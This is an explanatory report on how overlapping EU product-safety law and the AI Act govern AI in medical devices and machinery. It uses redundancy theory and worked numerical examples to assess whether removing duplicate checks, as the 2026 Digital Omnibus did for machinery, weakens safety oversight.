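# When simplifying overlapping rules weakens safety oversight of AI in regulated products

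## How one product comes under two sets of rules

Regulatory overlap occurs when two or more laws govern the same aspect of one product, such as its safety. In the European Union, sectoral and horizontal rules overlap for products that contain AI. Sectoral rules are safety laws for one kind of product, such as lifts, toys, machinery or medical devices. Horizontal rules apply across products, and the most important one here is the EU AI Act of 2024. A company that builds AI into a medical device has to satisfy both sets of rules.

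Governments have begun to remove such overlap to save companies money. In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempted AI in machinery from most of the AI Act but left medical devices under both the Act and medical device law. Critics of such changes fear that some of the discarded checks were keeping dangerous products off the market. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what the checks involve, which is easiest to see by following a single product.

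### A scan reader on its way to the hospital

*Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026) gives the example of a program that analyses a CT scan and recommends that a radiologist look at a spot that may be malignant. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), this software is itself a medical device. (A related law, the IVDR, covers tests on samples such as blood.) The maker first writes down the program's intended purpose, which determines its risk class, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest).

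The duties on a device's maker depend largely on the device's class, as the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of member-state representatives, explained in joint guidance with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, MDCG (2025). Most medical AI is in class IIa or higher, where an outside organisation must assess the product. The AI Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk AI systems". AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs outside assessment and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it, meaning a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. If a hospital writes its own scan reader purely for in-house use, and meets the MDR's conditions for doing so, the software needs no outside assessment, so the high-risk duties don't apply.

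Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The outside organisation is called a notified body. It is usually a testing firm, designated by an EU state and paid by the manufacturer. For the scan reader, the notified body receives a technical file containing a description of the software, the risk management records, the test results, and clinical evidence from patients who resemble those the tool is meant for. It also audits the company's quality management system, the written procedures the company follows to design, test and correct its products. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the EU.

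Before certifying, assessors review only a sample of device files, covering at least one device from each category in class IIa and from each group of similar devices in class IIb. A company with several scan readers can therefore sell one whose file no outside assessor has yet reviewed. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) confirmed that the same sampling applies to the documentation the AI Act requires.

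The same notified body carries out the AI Act check as part of this procedure. The company must also describe the data used to train and test the model and show how it looked for bias. It has to show that the software automatically records its own operation, that hospital staff can interpret and oversee the output, and that the system is accurate and hard to attack. Under the Act's Annex VII, assessors may ask for access to the training data or run their own tests, and if the data do not meet the requirements, the company must retrain the model before applying again. If the product passes, the company ends up with one technical file and, as Chakraborty and Setty read the Act, one declaration covering both laws.

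The second set of rules adds requirements, the evidence needed to meet them, and a second designation that notified bodies must obtain. It does not add a second inspector, so the phrase "double checking" can mislead. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies already designated for devices have 18 months to apply for the second designation. In the meantime, they may assess AI if the authorities have already examined their competence to do so.

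Both laws state their requirements broadly. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", for instance, but engineers need to know how representative that is. Harmonised technical standards supply the detail. If a manufacturer follows one, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirement that the standard covers. Device makers have had such standards for years, including ISO 14971 on risk management. For the AI Act, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC was still writing the standard on data and bias when MDCG published its guidance in 2025. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties for products to 2 August 2028, partly because standards were late.

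Both laws still apply after a hospital installs the scan reader. The manufacturer must collect data on how the tool performs, report serious incidents and correct faults. The hospital becomes a "deployer" under the AI Act and must also monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the manufacturer. National authorities check products already on sale (market surveillance) and can demand documents, carry out inspections, and order a company to withdraw or recall a product. By default, the authority that polices devices also polices the AI inside them. The manufacturer may have to return to the notified body for a new version of the model, unless that body approved the change as part of the original assessment.

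Much of the simplification happens through delegated acts, which are rules that the European Commission adopts under powers given by a law. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either of them can extend by another three. They do not vote on it clause by clause. The Commission must use delegated acts by August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties may be limited for products whose own sectoral law protects people equally well.

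### Duplicate, complementary and conflicting requirements

People in this debate use "overlap" for three situations that call for different remedies.

A requirement is a duplicate if it calls for the same evidence about the same hazard as another rule. Suppose the scan reader begins to miss tumours after a hospital replaces its scanner. Both the MDR and the AI Act require the manufacturer to have a plan for collecting performance data that would reveal the decline. A second plan with the same contents adds no protection, and the AI Act already lets companies include the plan it requires in the existing one if the protection is equivalent.

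A complementary requirement covers a hazard that the first rule misses. Device law makes it possible to trace who made the scan reader, which version it is and where it went. The AI Act also requires automatic logs of how the system behaved while it ran. If a radiologist finds a missed tumour months later, those logs might help investigators reconstruct what happened, which a serial number could not do. Chakraborty and Setty point out that the MDR does not require such detailed automatic logs. If the AI Act's requirement were deleted as a duplicate, investigators would no longer be guaranteed those logs.

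A manufacturer's legal requirements can conflict. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that a person can intervene or halt them safely, for example with a stop button. For a highly autonomous surgical robot, MDCG warned that the software should not allow intervention during critical parts of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. The guidance leaves the manufacturer to resolve this conflict through its risk assessment. Lawmakers dealt with another conflict by writing an exception. To find out whether a scan reader works worse for some ethnic groups, a company may need data on patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The amended AI Act permits this use only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate, and the company must delete the records once it has corrected the bias.

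Real requirements are harder to sort into these groups than the examples suggest. For instance, the MDR requires clinical evidence from patients representative of the intended use, while the AI Act requires a representative training set. Both requirements address much the same hazard, a tool that fails certain patients, but they call for different evidence. A clinical study can reveal the failure, and the training set may reveal its cause. The requirements are therefore not duplicates under the strict definition, though a manufacturer may feel, with some justification, that it is proving the same point twice.

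### Defence in depth

Even a true duplicate might be worth keeping if a different person does the checking. This is the principle of defence in depth, which uses several protective layers so that no single failure causes harm. It took its modern form in nuclear safety. Reactor designers in the 1950s had no long record of accidents to learn from, so they put successive barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel pellet, its metal cladding, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. In 1996 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advised the International Atomic Energy Agency, set out the principle as five levels, from preventing faults to emergency response outside the plant if everything else fails.

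James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, created the best-known image of this idea. In the version he published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000, each layer of defence is a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move. Some holes come from slips by people on the spot, and others from decisions made long before, such as a poor design or a staffing cut. An accident happens when the holes in every slice briefly line up.

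The scan-reading software has four layers of protection: the company's own testing, the notified body's review, the radiologist who looks at the same image, and the hospital and authorities who watch for errors afterwards. These layers protect patients only to the extent that they have different weaknesses. Suppose the company tested its software only on images from one brand of scanner, and the notified body relied on the company's results. The same gap would then defeat both layers, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

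Because one notified body applies both laws to one technical file, the AI Act's requirements work more like a way of closing gaps in an existing layer of protection than like a new layer. The automatic logs and the hospital's duty to monitor come closer to new layers. Models of redundancy can be used to work out more precisely how much safety a further check adds when the checkers share information.

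### Waste or safeguard

Most of those who want to remove the overlap are not arguing for less safety. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, uses the example of an AI-enabled glucose monitor in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. It argues that the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device and should therefore be managed under the device framework. A separate pathway for the AI component, it says, would repeat the assessment without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check". The association wants devices moved from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Act's high-risk duties apply to products only through their sectoral law. It says this would preserve the relevant requirements on data, risk management and human oversight.

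The other half of this case concerns assessors' time. In a position paper, the European Association for Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) described device certification, particularly for software, as "overly complex, time-consuming and expensive" and asked lawmakers to expand the capacity of notified bodies. In proposing to reform device law, the European Commission (2025) argued that weaknesses in the present rules reduce the availability of devices and so harm patients. For example, software that reads scans cannot help detect patients' tumours while it awaits certification. These complaints concern existing device law. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind device makers, so those duties cannot have caused the current delays, though further requirements could lengthen them.

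Opponents start from official guidance, in which MDCG conceded that the device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems". Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, write that those regulations could miss software that works less well for some groups of patients, or whose performance declines unnoticed as clinical practice changes. They add that the usual instructions for a device give clinicians little information about an algorithm's uncertainty. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the duties that give it meaning. The TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its views and MedTech Europe's are both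 worth discounting a little, because the TÜV-Verband's members sell testing and MedTech Europe's members pay for it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether, and when, device law will take over the AI Act's requirements if the Act stops applying directly to devices. MedTech Europe assumes that it will. Under the Commission's reform proposal, the requirements would return only if the Commission later adopted acts to restore them, and Palmieri and Nolte found in early 2026 that nobody had yet proposed any. MedTech Europe reported that the Council's preference for keeping both laws in force for devices prevailed in the Omnibus negotiations. The device-law reform reopens the matter. Parliament's health committee has kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament is due to vote in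 December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### What would count as evidence

Showing that simplification saved money requires comparing costs before and after the change. For the scan reader, the comparison would cover staff hours, notified-body fees and the months between application and certificate. Forecasts made before a law takes effect are weaker evidence, because they depend on assumptions about how companies and assessors will behave.

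Safety needs the same treatment but is harder to measure. The number of incidents will rise if hospitals use software to read more scans, so a rate, such as missed tumours per thousand scans, is more useful. Reporting rules can distort this rate too. If lawmakers drop the duty to keep logs, investigators will trace fewer errors to the software, and the recorded rate will fall even if patients are no safer.

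Finally, judging the reform's effect requires a comparison with a similar product whose rules did not change over the same years. Scanners and models improve anyway, and without a comparison those improvements will be attributed to the reform. The EU may have created a comparison by treating machinery and medical devices differently, but it is a poor one because a robot arm and a scan reader fail in very different ways. There is also no baseline from before the reform. The AI Act's high-risk duties for products begin in August 2028, so no manufacturer has yet had to bring a scan reader through both sets of requirements. For now, the evidence has to come from older cases in which a government added a check, removed one or gave it to someone else to carry out.

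## Theory: when a second check adds safety and when it does not

Scholars of public administration long considered it wasteful for two agencies to do the same job. The political scientist Martin Landau challenged that view in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an idea from engineering. Engineers build dependable machines from imperfect parts by adding spares, which is why an airliner can lose an engine and still land safely. Landau argued that government offices are also imperfect, so a reformer who removes every overlap may also remove the protection against one office's failure.

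### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose an inspector misses 10% of faults. A second, equally good inspector whose mistakes are independent of the first's will miss 10% of those, so 1% of all faults get past both. A third such inspector would reduce this to 0.1%. In general, n independent inspectors who each miss a share q of faults will together miss qⁿ. The cost of inspection grows in proportion to the number of inspectors, while each added inspector in this example cuts the number of missed faults by a factor of ten.

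In *Redundancy in Public Transit*, Bendor (1980) looked for this effect in American cities. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a rail district ran overlapping services. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail district had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because the two organisations were almost completely independent, a failure at one did not impair the other, and together they were more reliable than either alone.

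Washington, D.C.'s combined bus and train system was more reliable than Bendor expected, largely because of its conservative technical design. A well-built single system may therefore need less backup than a fragile one. But the Washington system's managers gave the old and ailing bus network too little support. A regulator that takes on AI alongside a familiar product could similarly neglect one of them.

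Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, apply the insurance argument to safety regulation. In their hypothetical example, the agency responsible for offshore drilling fails to enforce its own standards, but a Coast Guard inspection finds that a rig falls short. Sharing authority may also make it harder for an industry to win over its regulators, since the industry has to lobby more than one agency.

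A second inspector has to examine the products every time, because nobody notices when the first one misses a fault. This makes a backup more expensive in inspection than in public transport, where passengers notice a strike and take the train instead.

Adding a check also blocks more safe products if a product must pass every check before it goes on sale. Two independent checks that each wrongly reject 5% of safe products will together reject nearly 10%.

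### Shared causes of failure

The 1% figure depends entirely on the two inspectors making unrelated mistakes. Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear engineering in the 1970s, to allow for mistakes with a common cause. Let q be the share of faults that each check misses, and let β be the share of those misses that have a cause common to both checks. Then:

joint miss rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

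The term βq covers faults that both checks miss for the same reason, and the squared term covers faults that both miss for unrelated reasons. With q = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the two terms are 0.03 and 0.0049, so about 3.5% of faults get past both checks. That is well below the 10% that get past one check, but three and a half times the 1% that would get past both if the checks failed independently.

A third check with the same weakness would lower the joint miss rate only from 3.5% to just over 3%. Further checks could not push it below 3%, because they would all miss the same faults. Reducing β from 0.3 to 0.1 would help much more, lowering the joint miss rate of two checks to 1.8%. On these numbers, a regulator that can fund only one improvement should make the second check more different from the first rather than add a third.

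For the scan-reading software, shared test data is one possible common cause. Another is a harmonised standard that leaves out a hazard, since every assessor who works only from that standard will overlook it. Two assessors with the same training may find the same faults hard to spot, even if they never speak to each other. The value of 0.3 is only illustrative. Estimating β for a real pair of checks requires running both on the same products with known faults and recording which faults each one misses.

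An extra layer can also introduce a new way to fail. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States rushed more guards to its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that such efforts could make the sites less secure, because any added guard could be working for the terrorists. Similarly, adding engines to an aircraft lowers the chance that all of them will stop but raises the chance that one will catch fire and destroy the plane.

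Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation. Officials in the model hire more guards whenever security seems too low, but their capacity to supervise guards stays fixed. In an early version of the work, security rose at first and then fell before reaching its target, because infiltrators multiplied. The officials responded by hiring even more guards, which lowered security further. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not how often the problem occurs, because there was little real data on guard forces.

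Product checks carry milder versions of this danger. A second rule can force a design change that creates a hazard, as a mandatory stop button might during robotic surgery. Patients' records could leak from each extra organisation that holds a company's training data. Supervision can also be inadequate, as it was in the simulation. If EU states lack the staff to examine notified bodies properly for their second designation, they may approve bodies that are not competent to judge AI.

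### How people behave when someone else is checking

Unlike spare engines on a plane, people may make less effort when they know they have backup. Sagan calls this social shirking, and psychologists know a version of it as the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when they believe that others will. An assessor who knows that another body will examine the software may look at it less closely.

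Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined the numbers Sagan used to illustrate how adding guards can reduce security. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force as a whole is then 84% effective with two guards, 76% with four and useless with six, because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

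The collapse comes from subtracting a fixed amount each time. Bunn tried reducing each guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current level instead. On that assumption, the force peaks at about 92% effectiveness with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5%, the force becomes almost perfectly effective and stays that way with 15 guards. No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already staged to test their guards.

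With only two checks, assessors have to shirk severely before the pair does worse than one assessor working alone. Suppose a lone assessor would catch 90% of faults. Two independent assessors do worse only if each catches less than about 68%, since two people who each miss 32% together miss about 10%. A smaller drop is more plausible, and would still waste money. If each assessor slips from 90% to 80%, the pair misses 4% of faults instead of 1%, for the price of two full assessments.

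Guards may also perform worse when an organisation expands in a hurry. Bunn cites interviews that the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, conducted after the US nuclear regulator ordered tighter security. The interviews suggested that some plants had made existing guards work longer hours, cut corners on vetting and training, and held down pay. Notified bodies could face a similar problem when they have to find staff who understand AI while manufacturers are already complaining of delays. Bunn also points out that a larger force can make guards more effective. Guards who expect to be hopelessly outgunned may run away, and a larger force can require two people to be present for any critical task.

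Sagan's other concern was overcompensation, or taking more risks because one feels protected. A manufacturer might test its scan reader less thoroughly because it expects the notified body to find any mistakes. A radiologist might trust the CE mark and look at the images less carefully. In the beta-factor example, a second check cuts the share of faults missed from 10% to 3.5%, so manufacturers would have to submit nearly three times as many faults before the public was worse off. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation alone did not make security backfire, but it made the system more vulnerable to a common cause of failure.

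Checkers may also have goals of their own. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. Each agency chooses its own policy or decides how hard to work. Having several agencies can help a leader whose goals differ from theirs, but it helps less if even one agency has roughly the same goals as the leader. If each agency leaves the effort to the others, several may achieve less than one would.

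Ting also finds that a second agency can be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from the first. This is relevant to notified bodies, which have a reason to be lenient because manufacturers pay them. An EU state that designates a notified body can also withdraw the designation. If that threat is credible, it may provide some of the protection of a second assessor at a lower cost. If states never withdraw designations, the argument for a second assessor is stronger.

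### Coordination as an alternative to removal

In *Duplicative Delegations*, Marisam (2011) found that many US statutes seem to give two agencies the same power. Congress seldom intended one agency to back up the other, and most of the overlaps are accidents of broad or ambiguous drafting or by-products of some other aim. They may still be useful. In *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, Foarta (2022) argues that giving the same task to several agencies of different capacity can help voters hold politicians to account, even though it looks inefficient.

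New technology often creates overlaps by blurring the boundaries between agencies. When companies began producing genetically modified organisms in large numbers in the 1980s, the US agencies for food and drugs, agriculture and the environment had overlapping claims to regulate them. Companies complained that oversight was slow and duplicative. In 1986 a White House working group issued a framework of more than 100 pages that divided the work among the agencies.

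Agencies more often deal with an overlap by leaving part of the work to each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the workplace safety agency OSHA both had authority over working conditions at nuclear plants. They agreed that the commission would handle radiation and other nuclear risks, while OSHA would handle the remaining hazards. Such a division saves effort and loses little, as long as each agency does its share.

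In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Coast Guard's "mere possession" of unused authority over seamen's working conditions did not prevent OSHA from regulating them. The same distinction between having a power and using it applies to the proposed reform of EU device law, which would leave it to the European Commission to restore the AI Act's requirements for devices. Until the Commission did so, nobody would have to check for the hazards those requirements cover.

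Marisam doubts that redundancy among agencies is usually worth its cost. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, provides some evidence of that cost. It found that contractors in public-private partnerships in China had higher compliance costs where there was more redundancy. Yet *Duplicative Delegations* recommends screening out duplication after laws are written and letting some of it persist, because writing laws with no overlap would be too expensive.

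Freeman and Rossi are warier of removing overlap, because agencies assigned the same task may carry it out differently. For example, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce US competition law, but only the department pursues criminal penalties. Merging agencies can also move a problem without solving it. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than 40 agencies after 2001, but disputes over who should investigate drug trafficking continued.

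Freeman and Rossi therefore prefer coordination. A law can require one agency to consult another before it acts. Agencies can sign agreements on who does what, or write a rule together, as the US environmental and road safety agencies have done. The aim is to keep each agency's expertise while sparing companies contradictory demands.

Coordination can weaken a second check because, as the beta-factor model shows, the more two checkers share, the more likely they are to make the same mistake. Marisam describes an agreement under which the Army Corps of Engineers defers to the federal energy regulator, as far as the law allows, on whether a pipeline is needed and what the alternatives are. The agreement saves time, but it removes most of the value of a second opinion on those questions. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against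 treating overlap and coordination as one issue. Two agencies can have the same task and work separately, or have different tasks and work closely together.

For product safety, this suggests that assessors should share paperwork but make their judgements separately. A manufacturer could submit one technical file to two assessors, who would each run their own tests before seeing the other's conclusions. In the EU, one notified body assesses a medical device under both laws, which saves more money but means no second assessor can catch what the first one missed.

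### One hundred faults

Suppose, as an invented example, that a group of products contains 100 faults. Eighty are ordinary, such as a loose connection, and 20 are specific to AI, such as a model that works badly for older patients. The sectoral check catches 90% of the ordinary faults but only 20% of the AI-specific ones. A separate AI check catches 30% of the ordinary faults and 80% of the AI-specific ones. The two checks make mistakes independently.

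The table also includes a merged check, in which the sectoral assessor fully takes over the AI requirements and catches 90% of ordinary faults and 80% of AI-specific ones. In the overloaded versions, the sectoral assessor catches 80% of ordinary faults instead of 90% because of the extra work.

| Arrangement | Ordinary faults missed (of 80) | AI-specific faults missed (of 20) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
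| Sectoral check alone | 8.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Both checks | 5.6 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| One merged check | 8.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Both checks, sectoral assessor overloaded | 11.2 | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| One merged check, assessor overloaded | 16.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |

Adding the AI check to the sectoral one catches 15.2 more faults, 12.8 of them AI-specific. Most of the benefit therefore comes from looking for a kind of fault that the sectoral check usually misses. According to Ghaffarzadegan, the engineer George Apostolakis made a related point in reply to Sagan when he questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy if one guard cannot necessarily do the job alone. By that standard, the two checks in the example are mostly complementary.

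The merged check keeps 12 of those 15.2 additional catches; the other 3.2 require two independent checks. If the two checks were completely dependent, so that the weaker one never caught anything the stronger one had missed, together they would miss 12 faults, as many as the merged check. A single notified body already applies both laws to medical devices, so the present arrangement resembles the merged check more than two separate ones. Moving the AI requirements into device law might then reduce safety only slightly, provided device law took over all of them. If it took over none, the number of missed faults would double from 12 to 24.

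Partial absorption falls in between. A merged check that caught only half of the AI-specific faults would miss 18 faults in total. It would have to catch 96% of the AI-specific faults to match two separate checks that are working well.

Workload can reverse the ranking. If the double load cuts the sectoral assessor's catch of ordinary faults to 80%, the two checks miss 14.4 faults, more than the merged check. They do worse whenever that catch rate falls below about 84%. This is the best theoretical argument for simplification, because removing a check could then improve safety as well as save money. But it assumes that merging reduces the load. An assessor who takes on the AI requirements without more time or staff may become just as overstretched, and the merged check would then miss 20 faults. Cutting duplicate paperwork would reduce the load under either arrangement.

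Whether the second check adds safety also depends on the mix of faults. With 20 AI-specific faults in every 100, even the overloaded pair does much better than the sectoral check alone. With only five, the overloaded pair would miss 14.1 faults and the sectoral check alone 13.5, so adding the AI check would make the products slightly less safe. On these numbers, the overloaded pair is safer only when more than about six faults in every 100 are AI-specific. A lift with one simple AI sensor could well fall below that share, while software that reads scans is likely to be far above it.

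## Legal texts: how the EU removed overlap for AI in machinery and other products

The Digital Omnibus on AI stopped the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to machinery, such as a forklift that uses AI to detect pedestrians and brake for them. The European Commission must now decide which of the Act's requirements it can waive for lifts, toys and medical devices. The Omnibus also changed the definition that determines which AI counts as high-risk, and made it easier for notified bodies to obtain their second designation. These changes carry different risks, mainly because some depend much more than others on what the Commission does next.

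### How machinery became the exception

The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, did not change the Act's list of product laws. It tied the start of the high-risk duties to a decision that standards and guidance were ready, with August 2028 as the latest date for products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), amendments adopted on 26 March, would have deleted Section A of Annex I and moved all twelve of its laws to Section B, on the ground that parallel rules could raise costs without improving safety.

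Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. According to Markeviciute, in *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus*, they had discussed exemptions for medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and watercraft, but only machinery got one. Markeviciute, who wanted more simplification, called this "far more modest than expected" and reported that some member states blamed Germany for not cooperating in time. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

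Trade unions thought the deal went too far. Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's position in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They attribute the exemption to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, and argue that the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplicate work. The text of the Act supports their second point, since three provisions let companies address AI risks within the risk and quality systems they already run. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidelines on using these provisions by 1 August 2027.

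The preamble gives two accounts of whether the AI Act overlaps with product law. In recital 37, the European Parliament and Council of the EU state that the Act deals with risks inherent to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and so complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". Annex I includes machinery law, so the statement covers forklifts. In recital 42, they justify the machinery exemption on the grounds that applying both laws "might lead to overlaps".

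Both statements could be true if recital 37 is about hazards and recital 42 is about procedures, since a company can face two sets of paperwork about different dangers. But the Omnibus does not name any machinery requirement that duplicates one in the AI Act. If recital 37 is right, exempting machinery removes complementary requirements that then have to be restored, and the Omnibus gives that task to the Commission.

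### What still applies to AI in machinery

Article 2(2) of the amended AI Act lists the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 6(1) sets out when the AI is high-risk. Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests under a plan agreed with the authorities. Articles 102 to 112 amend other laws and deal with transition and review. Three articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test programmes) also apply once the sectoral law contains its own AI requirements.

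None of this requires the forklift's manufacturer to check its training data or keep logs. Those requirements have to come through the Machinery Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027 without a transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026).

The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the essential health and safety requirements. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for other products. They must reflect the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) and in Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. The table compares these provisions with those already in machinery law.

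| AI Act duty | Must the delegated acts reflect it? | What machinery law already contains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Yes | A risk assessment that covers planned software updates and intended changes in behaviour |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | Yes | No rule on how representative training data must be |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Yes | For self-evolving systems, a record of safety-related decisions, kept for one year |
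| Human oversight (Article 14) | Yes | For self-evolving systems, limits on tasks and movement, and a way to correct the machine at any time |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Yes | Reliable control systems and protection against tampering |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Yes | Required only under some assessment procedures |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Yes | A general duty to correct and report products that present a risk |
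| Duties of deployers (Article 26) | No | Left to workplace safety law |
| Registration in the EU database (Article 49) | No | None |
| Fines (Article 99) | No | Penalties set by each member state |

Some of the missing items matter more than others. Losing registration matters little, because the AI Act requires it for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and not for AI that is high-risk only as part of a product. Fines may fall in some countries but not in others. Under the AI Act, they can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties.

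The deployer duties matter more. Under the AI Act, a warehouse using the forklift would have had to assign competent people to oversee the AI, monitor its performance and tell workers about it before putting it into use. Employers still have general duties under workplace safety law, and the Machinery Regulation lets member states add rules to protect people who use machines, as long as those rules do not require changes to the machine. Protection could therefore vary between countries.

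The list also omits Article 25 of the AI Act, which requires suppliers of AI models and components to give manufacturers the information and technical access they need to comply. A forklift company that buys its vision software from another firm would have to secure that information and access by contract. A large manufacturer can probably insist on this, but a small one may not be able to.

### Machinery law's own rules on AI

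Ståhl and Romani are right that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's obligations on training data, but they go too far in writing that it contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the Act's. In the regulation's recitals, the European Parliament and Council noted that machines were learning to perform new actions and that the old directive had gaps. They therefore extended the definition of a safety component to software and required manufacturers to take proportionate measures against malicious third parties.

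The regulation also requires outside assessment for some AI. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that always need it, so manufacturers cannot simply certify these products themselves. Most of the categories are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and the guards on drive shafts. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and another covers machines with such a system built in.

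However, the regulation's 38 definitions do not include "self-evolving". Suppose the forklift's software learned to recognise people from a million images, and the manufacturer froze the model before delivery. If "self-evolving" covers anything produced by machine learning, a notified body must assess the forklift. If it means software that keeps learning in the warehouse, the frozen model falls outside the category.

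The narrow reading could also exempt frozen models from the new requirements, as well as from assessment by a notified body. The Commission's delegated acts will cover only high-risk AI, which excludes AI in products that need no outside assessment. Yet a frozen model might fail to detect a pedestrian just as easily as one that keeps learning. This problem would have arisen under Section A too, so the Omnibus did not create it. But even a perfect transfer of the AI Act's requirements might leave much of the AI in machinery uncovered.

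Changes made after sale are another weakness in oversight. Under the AI Act, whose amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unplanned change is "substantial" if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. The Machinery Regulation sets more conditions. The change must create or increase a hazard and require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

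Suppose a contractor retrains the forklift's software on footage from one warehouse, and the software becomes worse at recognising people in dark clothing. Under the AI Act, the retraining would probably be a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation it might not be, because the remedy is better software rather than a guard or a stronger frame. Delegated acts cannot change the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification, which is in Article 3, because they can amend only Annex III.

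The same limit creates a drafting problem. The regulation defines the requirements in Annex III as relating to the design and construction of products, but quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting are company activities. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to reflect them, so the Commission can presumably add them to the annex. A manufacturer accused of failing to report an accident might still argue that a reporting duty does not belong there.

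### When a gap would open

The exemption has not so far removed any protection that would otherwise be in force, although Ståhl and Romani describe workers as being in limbo until August 2028. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to the forklift before 2 August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. Workers did lose a year of protection when lawmakers postponed those duties from August 2027, but that delay affects every product in Annex I.

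A gap will open only if the delegated acts are late or weak. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a machinery act, and either can extend the period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028. Manufacturers would then have only four months to adapt machines that can take years to design, so the Commission needs to adopt the act much earlier.

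The Omnibus has no fallback if the Commission misses the date. Machinery does not return to Section A, and the AI Act's requirements do not apply in the meantime. The European Parliament had proposed a safer mechanism in March. Its text would have deemed the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act to be essential health and safety requirements under machinery law, so they would have applied even if the Commission did nothing. But that version was narrower than the final law. It did not mention quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale or incident reporting, and it barred the Commission from going beyond the AI Act. The final law provides for more, but all of it depends on a further act.

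A weak act may be harder to prevent than a late one. The Commission must "reflect" the AI Act's requirements and ensure a "consistent" level of protection, but it does not have to copy the requirements. For example, it could reduce the detailed rules on bias in training data to a sentence requiring data of appropriate quality. Close to the deadline, a veto by Parliament or the Council would leave machinery with no transferred requirements, so a threat to veto might not be credible.

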